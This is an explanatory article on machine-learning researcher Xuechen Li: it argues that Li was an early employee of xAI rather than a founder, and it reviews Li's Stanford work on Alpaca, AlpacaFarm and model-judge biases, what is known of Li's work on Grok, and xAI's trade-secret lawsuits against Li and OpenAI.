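# Xuechen Li and the founding team of xAI

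## Was Xuechen Li a founding member of xAI?

Xuechen Li, a machine-learning researcher who studied language models at Stanford University, was an early employee of xAI but not a founding member. xAI, the artificial intelligence company that Elon Musk started in 2023, presented its founding team on 12 July of that year. The team had twelve people, including Musk, and Li was not one of them. Li began work there seven and a half months later, on or about 26 February 2024, when the company had roughly twenty engineers.

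xAI is the maker of Grok, a family of language models and the chatbot that runs on them. Musk and Jared Birchall, who runs Musk's family office, incorporated the company in Nevada in March 2023. Metz and McBride (2023), in *Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft*, reported its public launch that July, with a mission to "understand the true nature of the universe". Grok followed in November. The company has since changed both owner and name. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought it in February 2026 and later renamed it SpaceXAI. In October 2026 Musk said that SpaceXAI would become SpaceXSI, after President Trump called for the term "Super Intelligence", according to Chu (2026), in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*. Throughout Li's time there it was xAI.

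### How developers train a language model

Li's research and job both involved building such models, which happens in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict what comes next in a very large collection of text. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next word fragment, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) to make the fragment that actually followed a little more probable. The pretrained model can continue a text fluently, but it is a poor assistant. Given a question, it may well produce a second question, because lists of questions are common in the text it learned from. The later stages, called post-training, turn it into an assistant that follows instructions and reasons well.

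Instruction tuning is one kind of post-training, in which developers train the model further on examples of instructions with good answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) often comes next. People choose the answer they prefer from two responses to the same instruction. Developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score the kind of answer people preferred more highly. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers.

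Model evaluation means measuring how good the result is. When questions have known answers, evaluators can count the correct responses. An open-ended task such as drafting a letter has no answer key, so a judge, which may itself be a language model, compares one model's answer with another's.

### The team of July 2023

The best evidence for who founded xAI is the list the company published on its website on launch day. *Elon Musk launches new AI company xAI*, in IBTimes UK, copied the eleven names other than Musk's. Metz and McBride also counted twelve people in total and noted that most had worked at Google or at DeepMind, its London-based AI unit. Four months later, Beltran (2023) published a staff list for Fortune, *xAI org chart*, with a short description of each person, several of them taken from LinkedIn profiles. The table shows the July names beside those descriptions.

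| Founding team, July 2023 | Earlier work | Role at xAI as Beltran gave it, November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | Tesla, SpaceX; helped create OpenAI | CEO and founder |
| Igor Babuschkin | OpenAI, DeepMind | Member of technical staff |
| Manuel Kroiss | Google, DeepMind | Cofounder |
| Yuhuai (Tony) Wu | Google | No title |
| Christian Szegedy | Google, nearly 13 years | AI researcher and cofounder |
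| Jimmy Ba | University of Toronto | Not on the list |
| Toby Pohlen | DeepMind, more than six years | Founding member |
| Ross Nordeen | Tesla, nearly four years | Member of the technical staff |
| Kyle Kosic | OpenAI | Cofounder |
| Greg Yang | Microsoft, five years | Mathematician |
| Guodong Zhang | DeepMind | Technical staff/founding team |
| Zihang Dai | Google, more than three years | Technical staff |

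The right-hand column describes only five of the eleven people besides Musk as "cofounder" or "founding". Babuschkin, whom xAI had presented as part of the original team, is listed only as a member of technical staff. Job titles are therefore a bad guide to who founded xAI, and the July list is a much better one.

Silicon Republic quoted the team section of xAI's website, which credited members with the Adam optimiser (a widely used rule for adjusting a model's parameters during training) and with leading work on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT. The Adam credit refers to Ba, who wrote the 2014 paper with Diederik Kingma. Metz and McBride reported that it was the most-cited paper in artificial intelligence, with 95,460 citations.

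The same website named Dan Hendrycks as an adviser. He directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that had warned that year of existential dangers from rapid AI development. Neither he nor Birchall, who had incorporated the company with Musk, was one of the twelve. xAI and the press used "founding team" to mean the people on the July list, and a stricter legal reading of "founder" would not strengthen the case for Li. By 28 March 2026, all of the twelve except Musk had reportedly left, according to The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026).

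### When Li joined

Li is also missing from the November 2023 staff list. That alone would prove little, because the list also omits Ba, who was certainly at xAI. But the list does include two new members of technical staff, Xiao Sun, formerly of Meta, and Fabio Aguilera-Convers, who had spent more than eleven years at Tesla. Neither had been on the July website, and Beltran called neither a founder. So by November 2023, xAI already had technical employees who had joined after the founding team, and Li had not yet started.

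According to xAI's *Complaint* (2025), which opened a lawsuit against Li in August 2025, Li began "on or about February 26, 2024" as a "Member of the Technical Team", with duties that included developing and training Grok. The start date is background in the case and not part of the accusations. Li's title is close to Babuschkin's, which is another reason to rely on dates rather than titles.

The *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, cites an agreement on confidential information and inventions that Li signed on the same date, 26 February 2024. (A temporary restraining order is a short-term order that a court issues before deciding the facts of a case.) xAI required him to sign the agreement as a condition of employment, so he probably signed it on his first day of work.

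The order and the agreement are not quite independent sources. The order still has "Proposed" in its title, which usually means that the side requesting it wrote the text, and the agreement was filed as an exhibit to xAI's own complaint. But a dated contract is good evidence of when a job began, and xAI had no obvious reason to misstate the month it hired Li. Even if the date were wrong by several months, Li would not have been part of the July 2023 team.

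### "Initial group of approximately 20 engineers"

xAI wrote in its complaint that Li "was among the company's initial group of approximately 20 engineers". A reader who knows that xAI began with a small team of researchers might mistake this group for the founders.

xAI's founding team had eleven members besides Musk, and all eleven were still there in February 2024, since Kosic, the first to leave, did not go until that April. Even if xAI counted all of them as engineers, they would make up only a little over half of the group of twenty. The other nine or so must have been hired later, and Li's start date puts Li among them.

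The figure of twenty is believable. Abbany and Schwaller checked xAI's website in mid-May 2024 and found Musk and 34 other people on the technical team (*AI Lexicon — X*, 2024). If the team grew steadily from eleven in July to 34 in May, it would have had about 28 people when Li arrived. "Approximately 20" is somewhat below that, but hiring may have sped up in the spring, or xAI may have left some technical staff out of its count of engineers.

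The sentence comes just before a passage on how much of xAI's technology Li could reach, and a company suing a former employee has a reason to present that person as close to the centre from early on. Read plainly, the phrase describes the size of the engineering staff around the time Li joined, which was still early. *One of the original employees at Elon Musk’s xAI has left* (Mathews, 2024) cites estimates from the data firm PitchBook that the whole company had around 100 employees by late June 2024.

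### How the press used "founding" for Kyle Kosic

Startups often use the word "founding" loosely. A "founding engineer" may have joined in the first year without helping to start the company, and by that usage one could make a case for calling someone "founding" who arrived when there were twenty engineers. Kosic is a good test of whether anyone used the word this loosely at xAI, because Kosic was an engineer with no executive post.

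Mathews described Kosic as "a founding engineer and one of xAI's first 11 employees". xAI featured Kosic as a founding member of the team in a slide deck it sent to prospective investors, and his own LinkedIn profile said "cofounder". All three descriptions fit the July 2023 list, and the "first 11 employees" are plainly the eleven people on it besides Musk. Kosic and Li overlapped at xAI for about two months at most, and their standing differs because Kosic is on that list and Li is not.

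Later reporting also distinguished cofounders from other staff. Nolan (2026) wrote in *X-odus* that xAI had recently lost "two cofounders and at least six other researchers". The cofounders were Ba and Wu. The article describes Hang Gao, who left in the same period, as a member of the technical staff, and Li belongs in the same category.

### Which Xuechen Li

Several computer scientists publish under the name Xuechen Li, and a search on the name alone will mix up their work. The bibliography dblp, which indexes computer-science papers and numbers authors who share a name, has the xAI researcher as *Xuechen Li 0005*, with Stanford University and xAI as affiliations. It separates this Li from four others:

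- Xuechen Li 0001, at Shenzhen University
- Xuechen Li 0002, at Shanghai Warpdrive Technology
- Xuechen Li 0003, at Tongji University in Shanghai
- Xuechen Li 0004, at Guangxi University in Nanning

This is almost certainly the same Xuechen Li as in the court papers, because xAI said its former employee earned a doctorate in computer science from Stanford in 2024.

The dblp record also shows that Li co-wrote papers with two of the founders, Ba and Wu. Ba is a co-author on two of them, a 2020 paper on how the choice of training method affects what a model learns and a 2023 paper on AlpacaFarm, a system for testing methods that learn from human feedback. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, a large Stanford-led benchmarking project from 2022, lists both Wu and Li, but it has fifty authors, so they may not have worked closely together. The link with Ba is stronger and may have had something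 to do with how Li came to xAI, but that is a guess. Li had not yet finished the doctorate when Ba and Wu appeared on the company's website in July 2023.

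## What had Li worked on before joining xAI?

Li's best-known research at Stanford was about turning a pretrained model into a useful assistant without a large company's budget. Most of it was part of two projects from 2023: Stanford Alpaca, a small instruction-tuned model, and AlpacaFarm, a system that uses language models instead of people to judge answers. Li's earlier Stanford papers were mainly about training models on private data.

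### Stanford Alpaca

In early 2023, companies owned the models that followed instructions well, and university researchers had no comparable model they could easily study. *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) described a cheap substitute. Li was one of the project's five student authors and has written of starting, with labmates, the work that grew into Alpaca and AlpacaFarm.

The team began with 175 human-written instructions and answers from an earlier project, Self-Instruct. It put examples from this set into a prompt and had text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model, write more of the same kind. According to the *stanford alpaca* code documentation, each request produced 20 new instructions. The team paid OpenAI less than $500 to generate 52,000 different instructions, each with an answer.

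It then used them to tune LLaMA 7B, a pretrained model from Meta with seven billion parameters. The tuning took three hours on eight A100 processors and would have cost less than $100 at most cloud providers, bringing the total cost to under $600.

The five students compared answers from Alpaca and text-davinci-003 to everyday requests, such as drafting an email, without knowing which model had written which. They preferred Alpaca's answer in 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003's in 89. The test was small and the students had built Alpaca themselves, but a near-tie with a commercial model was still a surprise, even to them. Alpaca made up facts more often than text-davinci-003, and it gave the capital of Tanzania as Dar es Salaam, although the capital has been Dodoma since 1974.

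Taori and colleagues restricted Alpaca to academic research because LLaMA's licence ruled out commercial use, OpenAI's terms prohibited using its output to develop competing models, and the team had not built adequate safety measures. The team later closed the public demo, citing hosting costs and weak content filters.

### AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators

Alpaca's training stopped at instruction tuning. The usual next stage, RLHF, requires people to compare thousands of pairs of answers, which is slow and expensive. Companies had also published little about how they did it. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) built a simulator so that researchers could try out training methods cheaply and use human feedback only for the best ones. Li was one of four joint first authors, listed in random order.

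The team first tuned LLaMA 7B on 10,000 of the Alpaca examples. The tuned model then wrote pairs of answers to another 10,000 instructions, and annotators picked the better answer in each pair. The annotators were language models and people hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks.

A simulated annotator is a model with a particular prompt. The prompt contains guidelines for a good answer, some worked examples, the instruction, the two answers and a request to choose the better answer. AlpacaFarm has thirteen of these annotators. Five run on GPT-4, four on ChatGPT and four on text-davinci-003, and their prompts differ in wording, format and examples. The software shuffles the order of the two answers because the models tended to favour whichever came first.

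The thirteen simulated annotators together agreed with the majority vote of three people 65% of the time, and a fourth person did so 66% of the time. Neither figure is high, since guessing would give 50%. People often disagree about which of two answers is better, and the simulated annotators disagreed with them about as often as they disagreed with each other. A thousand comparisons cost $12 with the simulated annotators and $300 with people. In the NeurIPS version of the paper, Dubois and colleagues estimated that a whole experiment cost $70 with simulated feedback and $3,150 with human feedback.

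### Why the simulator adds random errors

For training, AlpacaFarm deliberately makes the annotators less reliable, for a reason related to the reward model. It replaces half of their choices with random ones, which reverses a quarter of all their choices.

With R for an answer's score, the formula that Dubois and colleagues used, known as the Bradley–Terry model, gives the probability that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B as

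$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}}$$

so an answer that scores one point higher has a 73% chance of winning. Fitting the reward model means finding scores that make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. The result is only an approximation of what people like. If a training method pushes hard enough towards high scores, it starts to produce answers that score well because of the reward model's mistakes. This is over-optimisation. With human feedback, win rates rose as optimisation went on and then fell.

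Feedback from a single GPT-4 prompt did not reproduce the fall because its choices were too consistent. Any one judgement differed from the majority of its own judgements about 10% of the time, compared with 35% for people. A reward model can closely imitate such a consistent judge, which leaves few mistakes to exploit. A researcher relying on this feedback would have concluded that heavy optimisation was safe. With thirteen annotators and the coin tosses, the rate of disagreement rose to 43% and the fall appeared.

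The random errors caused most of the over-optimisation, since the thirteen annotators still showed no fall without them. The team tried several error rates and kept 25% because it was the lowest that produced over-optimisation, so the simulator's success at reproducing the effect is weaker evidence than it looks.

### Which training methods did best?

AlpacaFarm scores a model by its win rate against text-davinci-003 on 805 instructions. A win rate of 50% would mean that the two models were equally good. If a judge prefers the model's answer on 443 instructions, its win rate is 443/805, or 55%. The standard error is √(0.55 × 0.45 / 805), or about 1.75 percentage points, so chance alone would rarely produce a win rate 5 points above 50%.

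In the simulated column of the results table, language models supplied both the feedback and the final judgements, and in the human column people supplied both.

| Method | What it does | Simulated win rate | Human win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Instruction tuning on 10,000 examples only | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Proximal policy optimization (PPO) | Reinforcement learning towards high reward-model scores, with a penalty for moving far from the starting model | 46.8% | 55.1% |
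| Best-of-1024 | Writes 1,024 answers and returns the one with the highest score | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration | Tunes the model on the winners of best-of-n | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| Binary FeedME | Tunes the model on the preferred answer in each pair | 36.6% | 37.9% |
| Direct preference optimization (DPO) | Makes preferred answers more probable than rejected ones, without a separate reward model | 46.8% | Not tested |
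| Quark | Repeatedly tunes the model on its own highest-scoring answers | 35.6% | Not tested |
| Binary reward conditioning | Tunes on both answers with a good or bad label, then asks for good ones | 32.4% | Not tested |

The percentages in the two columns are quite different, but the order is nearly the same, which is what a researcher needs to choose a method. When models the team had not trained, such as GPT-4 and ChatGPT, are included, only two neighbouring pairs change places, and the rank correlation is 0.98, where 1 means identical order. Without those models it is 0.94, based on only six systems.

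One of the swaps put PPO ahead of ChatGPT among human judges, 55.1% to 52.9%. The judges liked long answers, and the team had told ChatGPT to keep its answers under 1,000 characters, so the result doesn't show that a seven-billion-parameter model had overtaken ChatGPT. Without the limit, and with a slightly different simulated judge, ChatGPT scored 89% and PPO 44%.

The simulator was also much better for choosing a method than for training a finished model. A PPO model trained on the noisy simulated feedback won 43% of comparisons judged by people, slightly less than the model it had started from. Training on human feedback gave 55%. Training on the consistent GPT-4 feedback gave 50%, so the features that made the simulator realistic also made its feedback worse to learn from.

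These 2023 results are about small models and simple, single requests. The method also relied on a judge much stronger than the model in training, which a laboratory building the strongest model does not have. The practice of using models as judges lasted, and *BabelJudge* (2026) describes it as routine, both for scoring benchmarks and for collecting the preferences used in RLHF.

### What is wrong with model judges?

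The best-known problem is length. Dubois and colleagues found that people chose the longer answer 62% of the time and their simulated annotators 64%. People chose the answer with a list 69% of the time, and the simulated annotators 63%. A simulator of human feedback should reproduce these preferences, but the preference for length became a problem when the same approach was used for a public leaderboard, AlpacaEval, because developers could climb the rankings by making their models wordier. AlpacaEval's citation lists Li as first author.

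Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, measured how easy this was. One version of GPT-4 had a win rate of 22.9% when they asked it to be concise and 64.3% when they asked it to be detailed. They corrected for length with a regression that predicts each verdict from the model's identity, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. Setting the length term to zero estimates the win rate if both answers had been equally long. With this correction, the same two prompts scored 41.9% and 51.6%. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

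A longer answer can deserve to win because it contains more information. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, a 2025 workshop paper, splits the win rate into "desirability", which covers qualities such as correctness and does not depend on length, and "information mass", which depends on length. If that is right, a correction that removes every effect of length may also remove some credit for useful content.

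Two recent papers disagree about how much length bias remains. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, including models from that spring, and found almost no correlation between length and verdict (below 0.011 for every judge). Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested five of those 21 models and found that three clearly preferred longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred shorter ones. The results probably conflict because the papers used different kinds of test pairs. Soumik padded answers to nearly three times their length, so an unbiased judge should have called a tie, while Norman and colleagues used ordinary pairs that differed in quality as well as length. Soumik's test isolates the bias better, so I would not treat length bias as solved.

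Soumik found a larger effect from formatting. Four of the five model judges strongly preferred an answer with headings and bullet points to plain prose with the same content. On a sample of 30 such pairs, those four chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average. The models' preference for formatting therefore went beyond human taste, whereas the preference for length in AlpacaFarm largely reflected it.

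The order of the answers still affects some judges' verdicts. Norman and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B gave very repeatable verdicts but leaned heavily towards one position. A judge can do both, since one that always picks the first answer is perfectly repeatable. A common remedy is to run each comparison in both orders and record a tie when the verdicts conflict. In Soumik's tests, combining this with a scoring guide and step-by-step reasoning raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people by 11.5 percentage points.

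Two other papers suggest that the biases extend beyond text-only judges. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) reports that judges of combined text and images favour long answers and their own output. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites evidence that reward models also favour long answers, so replacing a judge with a reward model does not avoid that bias.

Norman and colleagues also object to using raw agreement, because some of it is due to chance. They prefer Cohen's κ, which is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). If chance agreement is 50%, AlpacaFarm's 65% becomes a κ of 0.30, and the human figure of 66% becomes 0.32. Both look much less impressive, but they are still close. AlpacaFarm's main claim was about the ranking of methods, which can be right even when many individual verdicts are wrong, as long as the errors do not favour one method.

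### Evaluation, calibration and privacy

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), the benchmarking project with fifty authors, is the hardest of these projects to credit to any one person. Li is listed 47th on dblp, but most of the list is alphabetical by first name, so the position doesn't indicate how much Li contributed. The Alpaca team named HELM as the starting point for a more rigorous evaluation of its model and hoped the benchmark would come to include more open-ended instructions.

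Li was the second of four authors on *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024). They wanted a model's stated confidence to help its readers make accurate forecasts. For example, about 40% of the answers to which a reader gives a 40% chance should be right. They first sampled many paragraphs on the same topic from a model and had another model merge them into one, with confidence statements based on how often each claim appeared. They tuned the original model on these summaries, then used reinforcement learning. During this training, a simulated reader used the model's paragraph to answer a related question, and the reward was the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the correct answer. This penalized confident mistakes far more than cautious ones. The method made Meta's Llama 2 7B much better calibrated than versions tuned for factual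 accuracy, at about the same accuracy.

The privacy research came earlier, and Li led its best-known paper. *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners* (Li, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021) dealt with the risk that a model memorises sensitive training examples. Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the result. Adding or removing a record can change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a very small allowance δ. At ε = 3, one of the two privacy levels in the paper, the factor is about 20.

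To do this, the training program caps each example's influence on an update and then adds random noise. Li and colleagues found that larger pretrained models did better under private tuning with suitable settings, such as large batches of examples. Researchers had expected the noise to ruin large models, because its total size grows with the number of parameters. Li and colleagues also introduced "ghost clipping", which calculates how much to shrink each example's contribution without storing that contribution in full. It cut memory use to nearly that of ordinary training, but required one extra pass through the model for each batch. Li has written that this research led to Microsoft's first deployment of differentially private machine learning.

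### Li's stated aims

As a doctoral student, Li described a long-term interest in building "general problem-solving AI" and making it "widely useful", and a focus at the time on "data, evals, and scaling human supervision". The Alpaca projects fit that focus well, especially AlpacaFarm, which is an attempt to get more use out of a small amount of human judgement.

In a 2023 profile for a Meta research fellowship, Li described developing methods to make AI pipelines "trustworthy and safe". The profile also mentions privacy and secure computation, so "safe" seems to refer more to protecting data than to controlling advanced AI. Li also co-wrote *Exploiting Programmatic Behavior of LLMs*, a paper on the malicious use of language models that appeared at a security workshop in 2024. dblp lists no position paper by Li on alignment or the risks of more advanced systems, though Li may have discussed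 these topics in talks or on social media.

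## What is publicly known of Li's work on Grok?

According to xAI, Li helped to develop and train Grok. No public source appears to identify which version, training stage or technique Li worked on. Others built the first version, which xAI launched in November 2023, more than three months before Li arrived.

### Grok releases during Li's employment

Li worked at xAI from 26 February 2024 to 1 August 2025, a little over 17 months. These were the main Grok releases of that period:

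| Release | Date | Time since Li started |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-1 weights (the model's parameters, free to download) | 17 March 2024 | 20 days |
| Grok-1.5 | 28 March 2024 | 31 days |
| Grok-1.5V, which also reads images | April 2024 | One to two months |
| Grok-2 and Grok-2 mini, in beta | 13 August 2024 | Five and a half months |
| Grok-2, version 1212 | 12 December 2024 | Nine and a half months |
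| Grok 3 | February 2025 | About a year |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | Over 16 months |

The dates for Grok-1 and Grok-2 come from xAI's *Open Release of Grok-1* (2024) and *Grok-2 Beta Release* (2024). The date for Grok-1.5 is that of the company's announcement, which Reuters covered in *Musk's xAI to launch improved version of chatbot* (The Express Tribune, 2024). Musk and several xAI researchers unveiled Grok 4 in a late-night livestream, according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025). The month for Grok-1.5V comes from a weaker source, VIPS's *Grok 1.5*, a college teaching page.

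The December date comes from the *Grok 3* page of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models. The page dates Grok 3 itself to 9 April 2025, about two months after the launch, probably because outside developers could first build on it then.

A model's release during Li's employment does not show that Li worked on it, and Grok-1 is the clearest example. In March 2024, when Li was on the staff, xAI released the model as it stood at the end of pretraining, with no instruction tuning or other post-training. xAI had finished that pretraining in October 2023, before Li joined.

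Grok-1.5 followed eleven days later. Li had been at xAI for about a month by then, long enough to help with final tuning or tests but hardly long enough to shape the model's pretraining. Grok-2 is the first model that Li could have worked on from near the beginning. The download page for its weights, xAI's *Grok 2*, describes it as a model "trained and used at xAI in 2024", and Li was there for all but the first eight weeks of that year. The technical team had 34 people besides Musk in May 2024, and the company had one main product, so it would be surprising if an engineer there had not worked on Grok at all.

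### What xAI told the courts

The fullest description of Li's job comes from the complaint xAI filed in 2025, when it sued Li over how the job ended. xAI wrote that Li's responsibilities "included developing and training Grok" and that Li had "access to and responsibility for components across the entirety of xAI's technology stack". It also wrote that it had valued Li's contributions. The passage on Li's employment gives no more detail about the work, and "developing and training" could cover anything from preparing data to running the final tests.

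The phrase about the whole technology stack may reflect how xAI was organised rather than Li's seniority. In an undated job advert, *Member of Technical Staff, Post-training*, xAI said that it encouraged engineers to work across several areas and that all engineers and researchers therefore had the same title. If that was already the practice in 2024, many of Li's colleagues could have had similarly broad duties.

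xAI also had a legal reason to describe Li's access as wide. It was accusing Li of taking confidential files, which Li denies, and the more Li could reach, the more serious the accusation looked. In the very next paragraph, though, xAI called Li's access to confidential documents "restricted and controlled". It needed that as well, because federal law protects a trade secret only if the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. The two descriptions can both be true, since a company can give someone access to many systems and still control how they use them. But a lawyer drafting the complaint had reason to choose each of those phrases, so neither is a neutral account of Li's role.

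xAI gave a narrower description in 2026, in a separate lawsuit against OpenAI that a judge has since dismissed. The company filed an amended complaint in March, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*. It alleged that OpenAI had wanted secrets connected with Grok 4 because OpenAI was "lagging" in reinforcement learning and post-training techniques that Li understood, as Stempel (2026), in *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI*, reported for Reuters. OpenAI has said that it never acquired any xAI secrets.

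This is the closest thing on record to a specialism for Li at xAI, and it fits the Stanford research well, but the evidence is thin. "Lagging" is a quotation from xAI, but the remark about what Li understood is in Stempel's words, so little can be inferred from the choice of verb. Even taken literally, the remark doesn't show that Li invented the technique or ran it. In a small company where people moved between areas, an engineer could have learned from colleagues how Grok 4's post-training worked. xAI again had an interest in describing Li this way, because its case against OpenAI depended on Li knowing something that OpenAI did not.

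I accept the general claim that Li helped train Grok, because xAI knew what its engineers did and Li's lawyers could easily have exposed a false statement about ordinary duties. I trust the two complaints less on how important Li was, because xAI had a reason to exaggerate that. Press descriptions do not help much either, because they use distinctions that xAI's own job titles did not make. Stempel called Li a "senior engineer", and Bloomberg Government used both "engineer" and "researcher".

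### Public credit for Grok

Some of Li's former colleagues have said publicly which parts of Grok they worked on. Haotian Liu, a computer-vision researcher, claims on a personal website to have been a core contributor to Grok-1.5V and Grok-2 and to have led the vision work on Grok 3. Tianle Li, a different person from Xuechen Li, reports being a core contributor to Grok 4, working on synthetic datasets, evaluation and tool use, and leading reinforcement learning for Grok 4.1. These accounts are self-reported, but they are far more specific than anything in the complaints.

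No contributor list, talk or post appears to give Xuechen Li this kind of credit, though one may exist in a recording or social media thread that is hard to find. A credit to "Li" for post-training or evaluation at xAI could easily refer to Tianle Li, who worked on both.

Li's publication list on dblp, last updated in December 2025, has no paper about Grok and nothing dated after 2024. The newest research listed is the paper on linguistic calibration, which appeared around the beginning of April 2024. Li had been at xAI for about five weeks by then, so most of the work presumably took place at Stanford.

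This lack of credit is only weak evidence that Li's part was small. xAI told the court that trade secrets covered nearly everything it developed, and listed "tuning methods" among the examples. Li had signed an agreement not to disclose confidential information during or after the job. Liu and Tianle Li wrote their pages while working at xAI, but Xuechen Li left in August 2025 and had been sued by the end of the month, which is a good reason not to publish a list of achievements there.

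### How xAI evaluated Grok-2

xAI's post on Grok-2 gives a short account of how the company judged its models during Li's first six months. xAI employed people it called AI Tutors, who carried out tasks with Grok that resembled real use. At each step a tutor saw two responses, both written by Grok, and chose the better one according to written guidelines. xAI concentrated on two qualities, how well the model followed instructions and how accurate its facts were.

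xAI described this as "comparable" to the public voting on Chatbot Arena, where it had entered an early version of Grok-2 under the name "sus-column-r". It reported that the model was ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo, which were leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI at the time.

Chatbot Arena compares models from different companies, while xAI's tutors chose between two responses from Grok. If the responses came from two versions of Grok, the tutors' choices would show whether the newer version was better. If they came from the same version, the choices would be much less useful as a test, but they would be the kind of data that developers use to fit a reward model for RLHF. xAI presented the process as evaluation and did not explain where the pairs came from. It may also have used the choices for training, which would be normal in the industry, but the post is not evidence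 that it did.

xAI also tested Grok-2 on standard benchmarks with known answers. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score rose from 35.9% for Grok-1.5 to 56.0%, still below Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 59.6%. On MATH, which consists of competition problems, it rose from 50.6% to 76.1%. These were large gains for less than five months between announcements. They are results for a whole team, and nothing in them points to one engineer.

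### Did the Stanford research feed into Grok?

AlpacaFarm, the Stanford system that uses language models in place of human judges, resembles xAI's work with its tutors. In both, a judge uses written guidelines to choose between two answers to the same request. Li may have brought the method to xAI, but the resemblance alone doesn't establish that.

The resemblance is weak evidence, because AlpacaFarm imitated what companies were already doing. If xAI collected human preferences in 2024, it was following the same industry practice that the Stanford team had copied. The basic methods are now standard enough to teach in a short course. *LLM Post-Training* (Simini, 2026), a set of slides for a training programme at Argonne National Laboratory, presents supervised fine-tuning (the general name for methods such as instruction tuning) and reinforcement learning as the main parts of post-training,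 with practical exercises in both.

Shared mathematics is no better as evidence. Chatbot Arena, whose scores xAI cited for Grok-2, ranks models by Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. If E is a model's rating, the probability that people prefer model A to model B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(E(A) - E(B))/400}}$$

so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. This is the Bradley–Terry formula that AlpacaFarm used for its reward models, on a different scale. Replacing each score R in that formula with E × ln(10)/400 gives exactly the same probabilities. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model in 1952, and its use in two places shows only that both involve choices between pairs.

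The documented links are with two xAI founders who had been Li's co-authors, Jimmy Ba on AlpacaFarm and Yuhuai Wu on HELM. These links make it more likely that someone at xAI knew Li's research well, but harder to credit Li with any influence that research had. Ba and Wu were at xAI by July 2023, seven months before Li, and could have brought ideas from AlpacaFarm and HELM to the company without Li's help.

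Li's practical experience was plausibly useful at xAI. After AlpacaFarm, Li knew how to fit a reward model and recognise over-optimisation, and having already made the usual mistakes on a small model would have made Li a sensible hire. xAI's later statement about reinforcement learning and post-training is consistent with Li having done such work there. But Li's skills do not show that any particular method moved from Stanford to xAI.

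The difference in scale limits how directly this experience could have applied to Grok-1. The AlpacaFarm experiments used a model with seven billion parameters, while Grok-1 had 314 billion, about 45 times as many. Grok-1 was a mixture-of-experts model, so only 25% of its parameters, or roughly 79 billion, were active for each piece of text. That is still about eleven times the size of the whole Stanford model.

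The goals may also have been different. In AlpacaFarm, the reward represented what people would prefer in an answer to an everyday request, whereas xAI's claims about Grok 4 in the OpenAI case concerned complex reasoning. Developers often train complex reasoning using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which is also among Simini's practical exercises. A program checks whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is right, or whether code passes its tests, and the model receives a reward only if it succeeds. This requires neither a judge's preferences nor a reward model fitted to them. To the extent that xAI trained Grok 4's reasoning this way, the most distinctive parts of AlpacaFarm would have been of little use.

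No evidence shows that xAI used AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators for Grok, and there are reasons to doubt that it used them as published. All thirteen ran on OpenAI's models, and OpenAI's terms prohibited using its models' output to develop competitors. xAI could have used Grok as the judge instead, but using models as judges was already common by then, so the idea would not necessarily have come from AlpacaFarm. xAI would have had even less reason to copy the random errors that AlpacaFarm deliberately added, because they made the feedback worse to learn from.

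Claims that Li's other research influenced Grok are equally unsupported. The Grok-2 tutors checked factual accuracy, while the calibration paper was about whether a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A model can improve at one without improving at the other. Training with differential privacy would be a more distinctive sign of Li's influence, because it is unusual for a large general-purpose model, but there is no evidence that xAI trained Grok that way.

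## How did Li's time at xAI end, and what have the courts decided?

Li resigned from xAI on 28 July 2025, less than three weeks after the company launched Grok 4. Li planned to join OpenAI but never did. A month after the resignation, xAI sued Li, alleging that Li had copied confidential files before leaving. Li denies wrongdoing, and the case was still open when Reuters last reported on it, in June 2026. xAI also sued OpenAI. Judge Rita Lin, who has handled both cases, dismissed the OpenAI case in February 2026, let xAI try again, and dismissed it for good in June. xAI has appealed.

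### OpenAI's offer

According to xAI, Li had accepted a job at OpenAI before resigning and was due to start on 19 August. Li's last day at xAI was 1 August. OpenAI gave the court slightly different dates, saying that it made the offer on 28 July and that Li had accepted by 1 August, according to *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, part of the law firm Beck Reed Riden's running commentary on the two cases.

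The difference matters because xAI dates the alleged copying to 25 July. If OpenAI is right, it had made no formal offer by then, although the two sides were already discussing one. The companies may mean different things by "offer," since people often agree on a job before the paperwork arrives. The dates matter more to the case against OpenAI than to the case against Li, because an employee can break a confidentiality agreement without having another job.

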